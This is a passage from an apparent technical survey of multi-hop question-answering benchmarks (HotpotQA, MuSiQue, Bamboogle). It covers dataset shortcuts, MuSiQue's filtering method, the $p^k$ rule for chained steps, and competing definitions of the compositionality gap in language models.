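If weak distractors cause much of the problem, better ones should reduce it. Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs that best matched each question and used the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer as new distractors. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. It fell to 40.73 when the distractors also had to be about the same type of thing as the needed paragraphs, such as a person.

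They then trained the model on questions with the new distractors. Its score recovered to 60.10, or 58.42 with matching types, although it still read one paragraph at a time. The low scores had therefore come mostly from unfamiliar distractors, and only a little from a need for the second paragraph. The retrained model scored 59.12 on the original distractors, so it had lost some of the old shortcuts while adapting to the new distractors.

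Jiang and Bansal made their distractors by rewriting the paragraph that held the answer. One of their questions asks what award the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel received in a 1992 vote. A model could answer by matching the words about the vote, without identifying the father, so they added a paragraph about someone else voted "World's Best Defender". The exact-match score of their simplest model fell from 42.32% to 26.67%, and training on such paragraphs raised it to 37.65%. Because a model might learn to recognize the fakes by their odd titles, they also added genuine paragraphs with the same titles.

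Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that Jiang and Bansal's distractor paragraphs did not lower the scores of three later open models. Scores did fall with a complete false chain, in which one fake paragraph leads to another and then to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5's score dropped from 77.2 to 52.7 F1.

### Models that could have combined the paragraphs

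The single-paragraph model proves that shortcuts exist, but a model that sees all the paragraphs might still reason properly. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tested this with XLNet, a strong model of the time. They ran it on each question twice, withholding a different supporting fact each time, and kept the more confident answer. Only 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 F1 points depended on having both facts together, about the same as for a much simpler model, so progress on HotpotQA had largely come from better use of shortcuts.

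Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1 without the paragraph needed for the first step, compared with 68.7 on a similar set of complete questions. The model hadn't been trained specifically on HotpotQA, so it hadn't learned the shortcuts that way, though it may have remembered some answers. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that removing the evidence for one step prevented only 16.6% of current models' right answers on HotpotQA.

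### What a right answer means for a search agent

Redundant clues matter as much for a search agent as for a model with supplied passages. If 34% of HotpotQA questions need one fact and the rest need two, and Search-R1 gets each fact right 52.5% of the time (its single-hop average), its expected score is about 36%, compared with 28% if every question needed two facts. The one-fact questions would then explain roughly half of the gap between 28% and the 43.3% it achieved. Lucky guesses on comparison questions could explain some of the rest.

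An agent can also do well on HotpotQA without learning to search twice. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared agents built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. By the end of its training, one of them, Tree-GRPO, searched only once per question, and it got 29.5% of HotpotQA right by exact match. The paper's own agent averaged about three searches and got 23.5%. On MuSiQue, whose builders tried to block shortcuts, the paper's agent did better, with 8.0% against 6.6% for Tree-GRPO. Tree-GRPO had about 20 times as many practice attempts per training update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching more than once.

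An agent that searches only once hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut, because one search may return both needed passages. Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, searched a pool of 66,581 HotpotQA paragraphs and found both needed ones in the top five for 5,046 of 7,405 questions. An agent could properly combine the two paragraphs without searching again. This should happen less often when searching all of Wikipedia, which is much larger.

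Several searches don't prove that an agent took two steps, since the agent in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* averages about two searches even on single-hop questions. A 4B model in *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) shows a larger difference between the two kinds of question, averaging 5.5 searches on HotpotQA, which is multi-hop, and 2.7 on PopQA, which is single-hop. But it averages only 3.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which is also multi-hop.

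HotpotQA also includes a stricter test, in which a model must answer the question and identify exactly the sentences that the workers marked as supporting the answer. With supplied passages, Yang and colleagues' baseline answered 44.44% of development questions correctly, but it got both the answer and the supporting sentences right on only 11.56%. Developers of search agents usually report only the answer score. Trivedi and colleagues note that a model can pass even the stricter test by finding each supporting fact separately, without using one to look for the other.

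## MuSiQue: multi-hop questions built from tested single-hop questions

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from existing single-hop questions. They used trained models to find pairs in which one question depends on the answer to the other, then had people merge them into multi-hop questions. HotpotQA's crowd workers, by contrast, wrote two-step questions without knowing whether a reader could skip a step. MuSiQue also keeps the single-hop questions behind each multi-hop one, so researchers can score a model on both.

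### Connected reasoning

MuSiQue is designed to require connected reasoning, in which getting each step right requires the answers to the steps it builds on. The paper's counterexample is a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but the supplied passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so the reader can find the title without identifying him as the author. If the passages described three authors and the novel each was best known for, the reader would have to know which author the question meant.

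The steps in a MuSiQue question don't have to form a single chain. One question asks when the first McDonald's opened in England without naming McDonald's or England. The agent has to find out what "McDonaldization" is named after and which country the village of Horndean is in. It can look these up in either order, but it needs both answers before it can look up the opening date.

### How a shortcut hides the cost of extra hops

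Trivedi and colleagues explain their goal with the $p^k$ rule. If a model performs all $k$ steps of a question, each with an independent probability $p$ of success, it gets the whole question right with probability at most $p^k$. If it takes a shortcut and performs only the last step, it succeeds with some probability $r$, which is no higher than $p$ but does not fall as $k$ grows.

The table uses $p = 0.9$ and a generous shortcut with $r = 0.85$.

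| Expected score | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step performed | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| Last step only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut available on half the questions | 83% | 79% | 75% |

Someone who saw 85% accuracy at every length would wrongly conclude that the model handles four steps as easily as two, when it is performing only one step. Even if the shortcut works on only half the questions, the drop between two and four hops shrinks from 15 points to 8. Dataset builders therefore want $r$ to be lower than $p^k$, so that a model scores best by performing all the steps. With $p = 0.9$, $r$ must be below 66% for four-hop questions.

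For search agents, the steps of a multi-hop question are clearly not independent. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had GPT-4.1-mini search for evidence on MuSiQue's development questions and then judge whether the passages collected so far contained the fact needed at each step. They did for 68.5% of first steps, 43.7% of second steps, 30.7% of third steps and 18.5% of fourth steps. These rates would be equal if the steps were independent and equally hard. They probably fall because an agent that misses a bridge entity doesn't know what to search for next.

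Multiplying those four rates would give a 1.7% chance of finding all the evidence for a four-hop question. This is probably far too low, because an agent that finds the fourth fact has usually found the others. The model works better if $p$ means the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded. The powers of 0.685 are 47%, 32% and 22%, fairly close to the observed rates. (Only the longer questions have third and fourth steps, so the comparison is rough.)

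Steps can also affect each other when a model is given all the evidence. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, varied the positions of the two needed passages within a set of 18. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions correctly when both passages were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one passage in each place, it got 21.5%, which is closer to the lower score. They conclude that the least visible passage limits the whole chain. However, 21.5% is only slightly below the 23.6% or so expected if the model's chances of using each passage were independent.

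### The filter condition

To pass Trivedi and colleagues' filter, a question has to defeat a strong trained model in two ways. The model must fail each dependent sub-question when it has the passages but the earlier answer is missing from the sub-question. It must also fail every sub-question when it has no passages at all. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the supplied passages and $a_i$ the answer to sub-question $q_i$. Write $q_i^{m_j}$ for $q_i$ with the earlier answer $a_j$ masked out. The condition is

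$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \quad \text{whenever } q_i \text{ depends on } a_j,$$

$$M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i \quad \text{for every } q_i.$$

In the question about Namibia's presidents, masking turns "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" into "Who succeeded [blank]?" If the passages describe only one succession, the model can still answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba", and the pair fails the condition. The other half of the condition is meant to exclude questions that the model can answer from memory.

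In practice, the team applied a looser version, running the test without passages only on opening questions and setting cut-offs for average F1 instead of requiring complete failure.

### From single-hop questions to a dataset

The single-hop questions came from five datasets based on English Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Even small error rates matter when questions are combined, so the researchers had five trained models attempt each question. If no model's answer shared a word with the reference answer, they assumed the question was faulty and dropped it.

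They then looked for pairs of questions linked by a bridge entity, a named entity that was the answer to the first question and appeared in the second. The second question's answer could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to come from different paragraphs. Because different things can share a name, the team also used three automatic checks that both mentions referred to the same entity. Crowd workers later reviewed the pairs and rejected only 8%.

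The researchers then filtered the follow-up questions. They masked the bridge entity in each one and asked two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, to answer it from the right paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did not consistently identify the supporting paragraph. Only 26.5% of follow-up questions passed, so most pairs that looked like two-step questions were open to a shortcut. Of the opening questions, 74.5% passed the test without passages.

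The team joined the surviving pairs into questions of up to four hops. They also limited how often any one entity or single-hop question could appear, so a few popular facts would not dominate the dataset.

MuSiQue's training set shares no single-hop question, single-hop answer, or supporting paragraph with its development and test sets. A model that saw the paragraphs but never the question scored 3.4 F1 under this split. It scored 69.5 F1 when the questions were divided at random instead, presumably because it had learned which facts tended to be answers.

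The split prevents overlap only between MuSiQue's own training and test sets. Search-R1, for example, trains on Natural Questions, one of MuSiQue's sources, so MuSiQue's multi-hop questions are new to it, but some of the component facts may not be.

To find distractors for each question, the researchers used its sub-questions as search queries, with the bridge answers removed. They searched only among paragraphs that supported some other single-hop question, so that a model couldn't recognize the evidence by its style. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, a model that wasn't given the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, but its F1 fell to zero with the distractors chosen this way.

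Finally, 17 crowd workers, selected from 100 applicants, combined each set of sub-questions into one natural question. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions.

Trivedi and colleagues also repeated the filter on the development questions, using models trained on the finished dataset. In this test, 79.0% of follow-up questions and 87.7% of opening questions passed, a large improvement on the original pool. The newly trained models could still find a shortcut in about a fifth of the follow-up questions.

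### Unanswerable twins

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with an unanswerable copy. The wording is the same, but the answer to one randomly chosen sub-question appears in none of the supplied paragraphs. A model must say whether it has enough evidence and, if so, answer. It gets no credit for the pair unless it judges the evidence correctly for both questions.

Recognizing the unanswerable twins is hard for a model that ignores one of the steps, because it may never look for the missing fact. On the test set, a model that answered from a single paragraph it chose scored 35.7 F1 on the ordinary questions and 2.3 on the pairs. A model that could combine paragraphs scored 52.3 and 34.8. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so some of the twins may be answerable.

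Search agents are normally tested only on the answerable questions. An agent that can search all of Wikipedia may find the fact that the researchers removed to make a question's twin unanswerable, so the twins can't be used in that setting without changing the collection.

### The original tests against HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA

In their original comparison, Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on equal-sized samples from all three datasets and tested them with supplied passages. They also had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each dataset. The scores are token F1.

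| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, most common of three answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| People, best of three answers | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model reading only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model reading only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected-reasoning score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

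The single-paragraph model scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the other two datasets. The gap between people and models was also wider. The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below the human score of 78.0, while the gap on 2WikiMultihopQA was 3 points. The researchers describe the overall increase in this gap as threefold.

The human upper bound of 88.6 counts only the best match to the reference among three people's answers to each question. Even this score is well below 100, so some questions are probably ambiguous, faulty or too hard for careful readers. A model that scores in the high 80s may have little room to improve.

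The disconnected-reasoning score, or DiRe score, measures how well a model can do without connecting the facts. It comes from the test that Trivedi and colleagues ran on XLNet in 2020, which also works for questions with more than two supporting facts. They divide the facts $F$ into two non-empty groups, $F_1$ and $F_2$. The model answers once with each group missing:

$$a_1 = M(Q; C \setminus F_2), \qquad a_2 = M(Q; C \setminus F_1).$$

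If the more confident answer is right, the model has answered the question without seeing all the facts together. There are $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways to split $n$ facts into two groups, and the score is the best result from any of these splits. A four-hop question therefore gives a model seven chances to succeed by a shortcut, while a two-hop question gives it one. To rate a dataset, the researchers train a strong model on passages with facts missing and report its score.

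MuSiQue's DiRe score is much lower than the others, but so are its ordinary scores. With all the evidence, the type of model used for the DiRe test scores 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On both datasets, the DiRe score is about 80% of the ordinary score, so the low DiRe score alone doesn't prove that shortcuts account for a smaller share of what models get right on MuSiQue.

The experiment without the filter is better evidence. On unfiltered questions, a single-paragraph model scored 59.2 and a model that read everything scored 60.6, so reading more than one paragraph hardly helped. On filtered questions, they scored 32.0 and 42.3. The filter made the questions harder for both models, but it increased the advantage of the model that could combine paragraphs from 1.4 points to 10.3.

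Two models with similar overall scores performed differently as the number of hops increased. A model that split each question into sub-questions and answered them in turn scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 at every hop count. These results match the $p^k$ model, which predicts a steep decline for a system that performs every step and flat scores for one that uses a shortcut, although differences between the groups of questions could also contribute.

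### Scoring the parts and the whole

MuSiQue's sub-questions allow a much better controlled comparison of single-hop and multi-hop performance than separate datasets do. A researcher can ask a model for each fact separately and then ask the multi-hop question that needs the same facts. The sources, passages and final answers are the same in both cases, so they can't explain a difference in performance.

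In November 2026, Shin, Chen and colleagues made such a comparison in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,024 of MuSiQue's sub-questions and tested it on all 2,417 development questions with the supplied paragraphs. In one condition, the model answered the full question directly. In the other, it answered the stored sub-questions in order, with its own earlier answers filled in. At the last step, it also saw the original question. The scores are exact-match percentages.

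| Hops | Direct answer | Through sub-questions | Difference | Direct answer after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.1 | 63.4 | 20.3 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 55.7 | 16.5 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 51.5 |

On two-hop questions, the model scored 20 points higher when it was given the question already split into parts. It had the same paragraphs both times, so retrieval can't explain the difference. The smaller 2B model gained more, rising from 22.4% to 50.5%.

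The difference does not grow with the number of hops. Working through the sub-questions becomes less reliable as the chain grows, while the score for answering directly falls by only about five points. This is probably because a model answering directly often reaches the answer without completing every step. Working through the sub-questions requires every step, and an early mistake can carry into later ones.

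The final answer can still be right when an earlier step is wrong. Shin and colleagues had the 9B model answer four-hop training questions by working through their sub-questions. In 36.8% of cases, the final answer was right although at least one step differed from the stored answer, compared with 8.9% for two-hop questions. Some of these differences are only alternative names, which the researchers accepted for final answers but not for individual steps.

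The last column of the table shows results after further training. The model answered training questions by working through their sub-questions, and the researchers then trained it to give the resulting final answers directly. They did not check those answers against the references first. Three rounds of this removed most of the two-hop difference, while training the model on its own direct answers helped little. With training, the model could therefore make up much of the original shortfall using facts it could already find in the paragraphs.

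The same study shows why one single-hop average is a poor value for $p$. On two-hop training questions, the 9B model got 8.9% of first steps wrong but 39.3% of final steps. Most wrong final answers followed a correct first step. One possible reason is that a bridge answer has to be a named entity, while a final answer can be a date, a number or a longer phrase. A fair prediction for the whole question should use a separate success rate for each position in the chain.

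The comparison still combines two skills. The stored sub-questions give the model a plan, which a search agent would have to make for itself, and let the model concentrate on one step at a time. Researchers could separate the two skills by having the model write its own plan and then answer the parts one at a time.

### Search agents by number of hops

Shin and colleagues' model did not search. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested search agents on a newer dataset that also has a question for each intermediate hop. A language model wrote the questions and people checked them. Like MuSiQue's builders, You, Yu and Zhang screened for shortcuts, discarding a question if a model could still answer it with one of the supporting documents missing. The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, on questions whose steps must be done in order. In the predictions, $p$ is the square root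 of each agent's two-hop score.

| Agent | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5, predicted by $p^k$ | – | 33.7 | 23.4 |
| Search-R1 | 25.5 | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Search-R1, predicted by $p^k$ | – | 12.9 | 6.5 |

The fit is close for these two, but less so for others. Grok-4 got 34.2% of three-hop questions right, against a prediction of 26.9%. With only 111 three-hop and 84 four-hop questions, GPT-5's scores have margins of error of about nine points, so a close fit could easily be luck. Still, all 13 models tested did worse with each added hop on these questions, as one would expect if few shortcuts remain.

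You et al. traced most failures to a bad initial plan. In their example, the agent misread a long question about a college football kicker and searched for the first professional team he had faced, which the question didn't ask about. Longer questions are also harder to parse, so having more facts to find doesn't explain all of the decline.

### What the construction costs

MuSiQue has the same problem with wording. One question asks for the size of the German population in a "colonial holding" that is on the same continent as Aruba and was governed by the country that contains Prazeres. The reader has to work out that this means Brazil. Few people would ask for Brazil's German population this way, and an agent that handles such questions well may not be much better at the questions people actually ask. The crowd workers could improve the grammar, but they had to hide the bridge entities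 and use every sub-question.

Faults also accumulate as hops are added. If 5% of single-hop questions are faulty, about 10% of two-hop questions and 19% of four-hop questions will contain at least one faulty part. Even a perfect model's scores could then fall with more hops, following the same kind of curve as the scores of a model that makes reasoning errors. Human scores by hop count would help separate faulty questions from reasoning errors, but Trivedi and colleagues report only overall human scores.

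Some faults in a multi-hop question are easy to miss when each part of the question looks reasonable. For example, the four-hop question about the occupation of Vienna has a second defensible answer that the dataset doesn't list, because Napoleon occupied the city in 1809 as well as in 1805.

Others come from the supporting paragraphs. Mo and colleagues found that at 9% to 27% of steps, their agent had retrieved the right paragraph but the paragraph lacked the needed fact. The figure depends on how they matched paragraphs to steps. Their judge tends to be too strict, so the true rate may be lower. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) discarded 360 of 1,440 model outputs because dataset faults had left the answer out of the supplied text. Their sample mixed MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and they don't say how many of the discarded outputs came from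 each.

The filters also depend on the models used in them, so a question that Longformer failed in 2021 may have a shortcut that a current model can use, or may ask for facts that a current model has memorized. MuSiQue still seems reasonably hard for small models to answer from memory. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B five attempts at each question without search, and it failed all five on 93% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 76% for HotpotQA and 57% for 2WikiMultihopQA. Larger models have memorized many more facts, which is one reason to use versions like the one by Tao and colleagues, who rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names as answers.

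## Bamboogle and the compositionality gap: right on the parts, wrong on the whole

Shin and colleagues' comparison on MuSiQue, in which a model answers the sub-questions and the full question separately, follows a 2022 design by Ofir Press and colleagues. The earlier study measured the compositionality gap, usually defined as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. It also introduced Bamboogle, the smallest of the seven usual test sets, and self-ask, a prompting method that was a precursor to today's search agents.

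### Compositional Celebrities and the GPT-3 models

If web pages often state two facts together, a model may memorize the answer to a two-hop question as a single fact. The researchers therefore wrote questions that combined well-known facts unlikely to have appeared together in the training text, as Press (2023) explained in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, a talk about the study.

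One of the resulting datasets, Compositional Celebrities, contains questions about the birthplaces of famous people. One might ask for the currency of the country where Charlize Theron was born. Many pages state that she comes from South Africa, and many state that South Africa uses the rand, but few mention the actress and the rand together. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reuses the dataset, sorts 6,547 of these prompts into 14 types and counts 117 countries as bridge entities.

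Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models of several sizes. As size increased, single-hop accuracy rose faster than multi-hop accuracy, and the compositionality gap did not shrink. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 30 questions in 100 and combines them correctly for 18, while a larger one knows both for 60 and combines them correctly for 36. The larger model answers twice as many multi-hop questions because it knows more facts, but it is no better at combining them, since both models fail on 40% of the questions whose parts they know.

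A faster rise in single-hop accuracy is not enough to prove this, so researchers have to measure the gap itself. If the first model had got both parts right on 30 questions and combined them correctly on 15, and the second had got both parts right on 60 and combined them correctly on 40, the number of questions with both parts right would have risen by 30 and the number of correct answers by only 25. Yet the gap would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

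In newer model families, the compositionality gap does shrink with size, though slowly. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used four two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. The gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter model, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Two of the four tasks involve translation or arithmetic, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3.

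### Self-ask and Bamboogle

Press and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap and that self-ask improved on chain-of-thought. A self-ask prompt begins with a few worked examples. Each contains a question, a statement that follow-up questions are needed, and alternating lines labelled "Follow up" and "Intermediate answer" that lead to the final answer. Given a new question, a model that continues the pattern writes out its own sub-questions. Asked for the capital of the second-largest country in Africa, it would first ask which country that is and answer the Democratic Republic of the Congo, then ask for that country's capital and answer Kinshasa.

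Self-ask puts each follow-up question on its own labelled line, so a program can pick it out, send it to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer. Adding search raised accuracy further. Search-R1 runs much the same loop, but its model learns through training when to search, whereas self-ask relies on the examples in the prompt.

Compositional Celebrities is a weak test of this skill, because a model can split every question of one type the same way. Bamboogle contains only hand-written questions that a search engine answered wrongly. This selection favours agents that search more than once, since one search with the question's own words had already failed. This may partly explain why Search-R1's largest lead over one-shot retrieval was on Bamboogle.

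Developers of search agents report only how many full Bamboogle questions their agents answer, so their scores don't reveal the compositionality gap. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts split all 125 questions into steps by hand, then gave 16 models both the steps and the full questions. The models wrote out their reasoning and did not search. On average, they got each step right 69% of the time, both steps right for 53% of questions, and the full question right for 52%. In over 80% of the failures on full questions, the model also got at least one step wrong.

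When models write out their steps, Bamboogle mostly tests whether they know the facts. A search engine can supply missing facts, which probably explains much of search agents' improvement on Bamboogle.

### Three quantities under one name

Alazraki and colleagues call the one-point difference between 53% and 52% the "compositionality gap". Other researchers use the term for two other quantities, and an invented example shows how much the three can differ. A model attempts 100 two-hop questions and, separately, the parts of each question.

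| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| At least one part wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

All three of the following figures describe this one set of answers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 80% − 51% | 29 points | Alazraki and colleagues |
| Joint failure rate | 32 of 100 | 32% | Khandelwal and Pavlick's written definition |
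| Conditional failure rate | 32 of 80 | 40% | Khandelwal and Pavlick's chart |

The first two are related. If $B$ means that both parts are right and $W$ that the whole is right, then

$$P(B) - P(W) = P(B \text{ and not } W) - P(W \text{ and not } B).$$

The difference in accuracy is the failures to combine facts minus the questions that the model got right without getting both parts right, perhaps by guessing or through a shortcut. In the example, this is 29 = 32 − 3. The difference can therefore be close to zero even when a model fails to combine many facts it knows. On Bamboogle, the models got both parts right in up to a fifth of the whole questions they failed. They failed 48% of the whole questions, so the joint failure rate could be nearly 10% and the conditional rate about 18%, even though the difference in accuracy is one point. The difference can also be negative. Llama 3.3 70B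 got both parts right for 67.2% of Bamboogle questions and the whole question right for 71.2%.

The joint failure rate has a different weakness because it favors models that know less. A model that knows both facts for only 10 questions in 100 can have a joint failure rate of at most 10%, even if it never combines them. The conditional rate corrects for this and is the best of the three measures of how well a model combines what it knows. But it is computed on a different set of questions for each model, and a model that knows only famous facts may get easier questions.

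Alazraki and colleagues' dataset has a much larger gap than Bamboogle on all three measures. Each question combines a commonsense choice with a sum. One lists the tools in a garage and asks how many items will go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones must be stored there. The 16 models got both parts right 80% of the time and the whole only 51% of the time, the same totals as in the invented example. Both parts had been right in about three-quarters of the failures, so the joint failure rate was roughly 35% and the conditional rate roughly 45%. Self-ask reduced the difference in accuracy only from 29 points to 27. People got both parts right for 78.9% of the questions and the whole right for 82.8%, although different people answered the parts and the wholes.

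### Checking that the model knows the facts

All three quantities depend on what counts as knowing a part. The usual test asks each sub-question once. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts half of the time, depending on the wording. It will get both sub-questions right in a quarter of cases. The whole question requires both facts again in new wording, and the model will recall both in only a quarter of those cases. Its conditional failure rate is 75%, even if it combines the facts perfectly whenever it recalls them.

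*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by counting a question only if the model passes two tests. The first requires the model to state every fact correctly in response to several wordings, typically four. The second requires it to answer each sub-question correctly on its own. If the model recalls a fact half of the time, it would get all four wordings right only once in 16 attempts. Depending on the model, the first test removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that would have passed the second test alone. The failure rate on the remaining questions is a stricter version of the conditional rate.

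The questions are about historical dates. At "depth 2", the shallowest level, each asks which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Three models had similar factual stability, correctly answering between 87.7% and 89.9% of the fact questions in their various wordings. Yet at depth 2, the failure rate was 0% for Qwen3-8B, which was trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers. It was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained with human feedback, and 47% for DeepHermes-3, which was trained to imitate written reasoning.

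These rates come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions, so the 12% is three failures and the 47% is nine. The difference between no failures in 17 and nine in 19 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 0% and 12% could be. Yu and colleagues also ran three other sets of short questions, and the table gives the failure rates for all four sets in percent.

| Questions | Cases per model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepHermes-3 |
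|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two events far apart (depth 2) | 17 to 25 | 0 | 12.0 | 47.4 |
| Short chains of well-known facts | 360 | 0 | 10.8 | 16.4 |
| Harder questions about dates | 88 for Qwen3-8B | 3.4 | 50.4 | 40.2 |
| Mixed science and history | 88 to 100 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 23.9 |

Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate in every row, but its lead over DeepHermes-3 ranges from 3 to 47 points, and the other two models change order. The 47-point difference is evidence that factual stability does not guarantee that a model will combine facts well, but a poor estimate of how much training methods differ in general.

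In a better test of training, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on these kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning on questions of depths 2 and 4 cut its failure rate at depth 4 from 69.8% to 24.5%, while training it to imitate written reasoning raised the rate to 76.9%. Factual stability changed by only a few points in either case. At depth 8, which the training questions did not include, reinforcement learning reduced the failure rate only from 81.1% to 74.2%.

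Scoring errors inflate the failure rates. A second language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, and when a researcher checked 225 deliberately difficult cases, the judge had rejected over 40% of the answers that the researcher accepted. Some references are also too narrow. In one example presented as a genuine failure, a model was asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. It answered Yuri Gagarin's flight, but the reference answer is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Gagarin's 1961 flight also fell between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing, so the model was right unless it had to choose from a list that the example leaves out.

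Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented facts supplied in the prompt, such as family relationships. The model answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. The paper reports that it failed the full question in 88.9% of those 36, but the rates for the five groups of questions imply 5, 6, 11, 5 and 1 failures, a total of 28, or 78%. The corrected rate still supports the conclusion that supplying the facts does not fix the problem, at least for this one model.

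The main results cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions about dates. None of the models could search. The depth-2 questions are comparison questions with no bridge entity, so they are easy to guess. DeepHermes-3's failure rate of 47% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why a model can know both facts and fail to combine them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on where a model stores facts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each fact linked one entity to another through a relation. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared as parts of two-hop questions.

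After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later it also improved on questions whose first fact it had seen only in isolation. But when it had seen the second fact only in isolation, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long it trained.

A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. This model had eight layers and had identified the bridge entity by the fifth, so the layers above had to look up the second fact. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers learned to look it up, and the upper layers learned only to turn the result into output. The second fact was therefore stored in layers that had already run by the time the bridge entity was known.

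To check this, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, giving them in the network's internal form instead of as text. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. They then built a looped version whose top four layers shared parameters with the bottom four. Its second pass could use the same stored facts as the first, and it answered every type of two-hop question. Writing down the bridge entity should help in a similar way. The name becomes part of the text, so the model can look up the second fact starting from the lowest layer, as it would for a single-hop question.

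Other experiments fit this account. The GPT-2 models in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) learned facts about 100,000 invented people. For people who had never appeared in combined facts, they got up to 97% of single facts right but almost always failed on questions that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned much larger models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. These models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This is probably because real facts appear in many contexts in the original training data, including as parts of longer inferences.

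Small models can fail to combine two real facts even when they know both. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model knew 19 or 20 of the 20 facts at each hop but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With different wording, one model got 14 right instead of 12. The wording of the whole question therefore matters as well as the wording of the parts, but Yu and colleagues' gates check only the parts.

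### Answering at once and answering in steps

In these studies, the gap depends most on whether a model may write out its steps. Even two-hop questions are hard for models that have to answer immediately. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model answered at least 99.1% of single-hop questions about birth years correctly. When the question required first identifying another person, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens (word pieces) of background text accompanied the question.

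The largest commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer (radon, in this case) without writing out any reasoning. The questions had enough possible answers that guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time.

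| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

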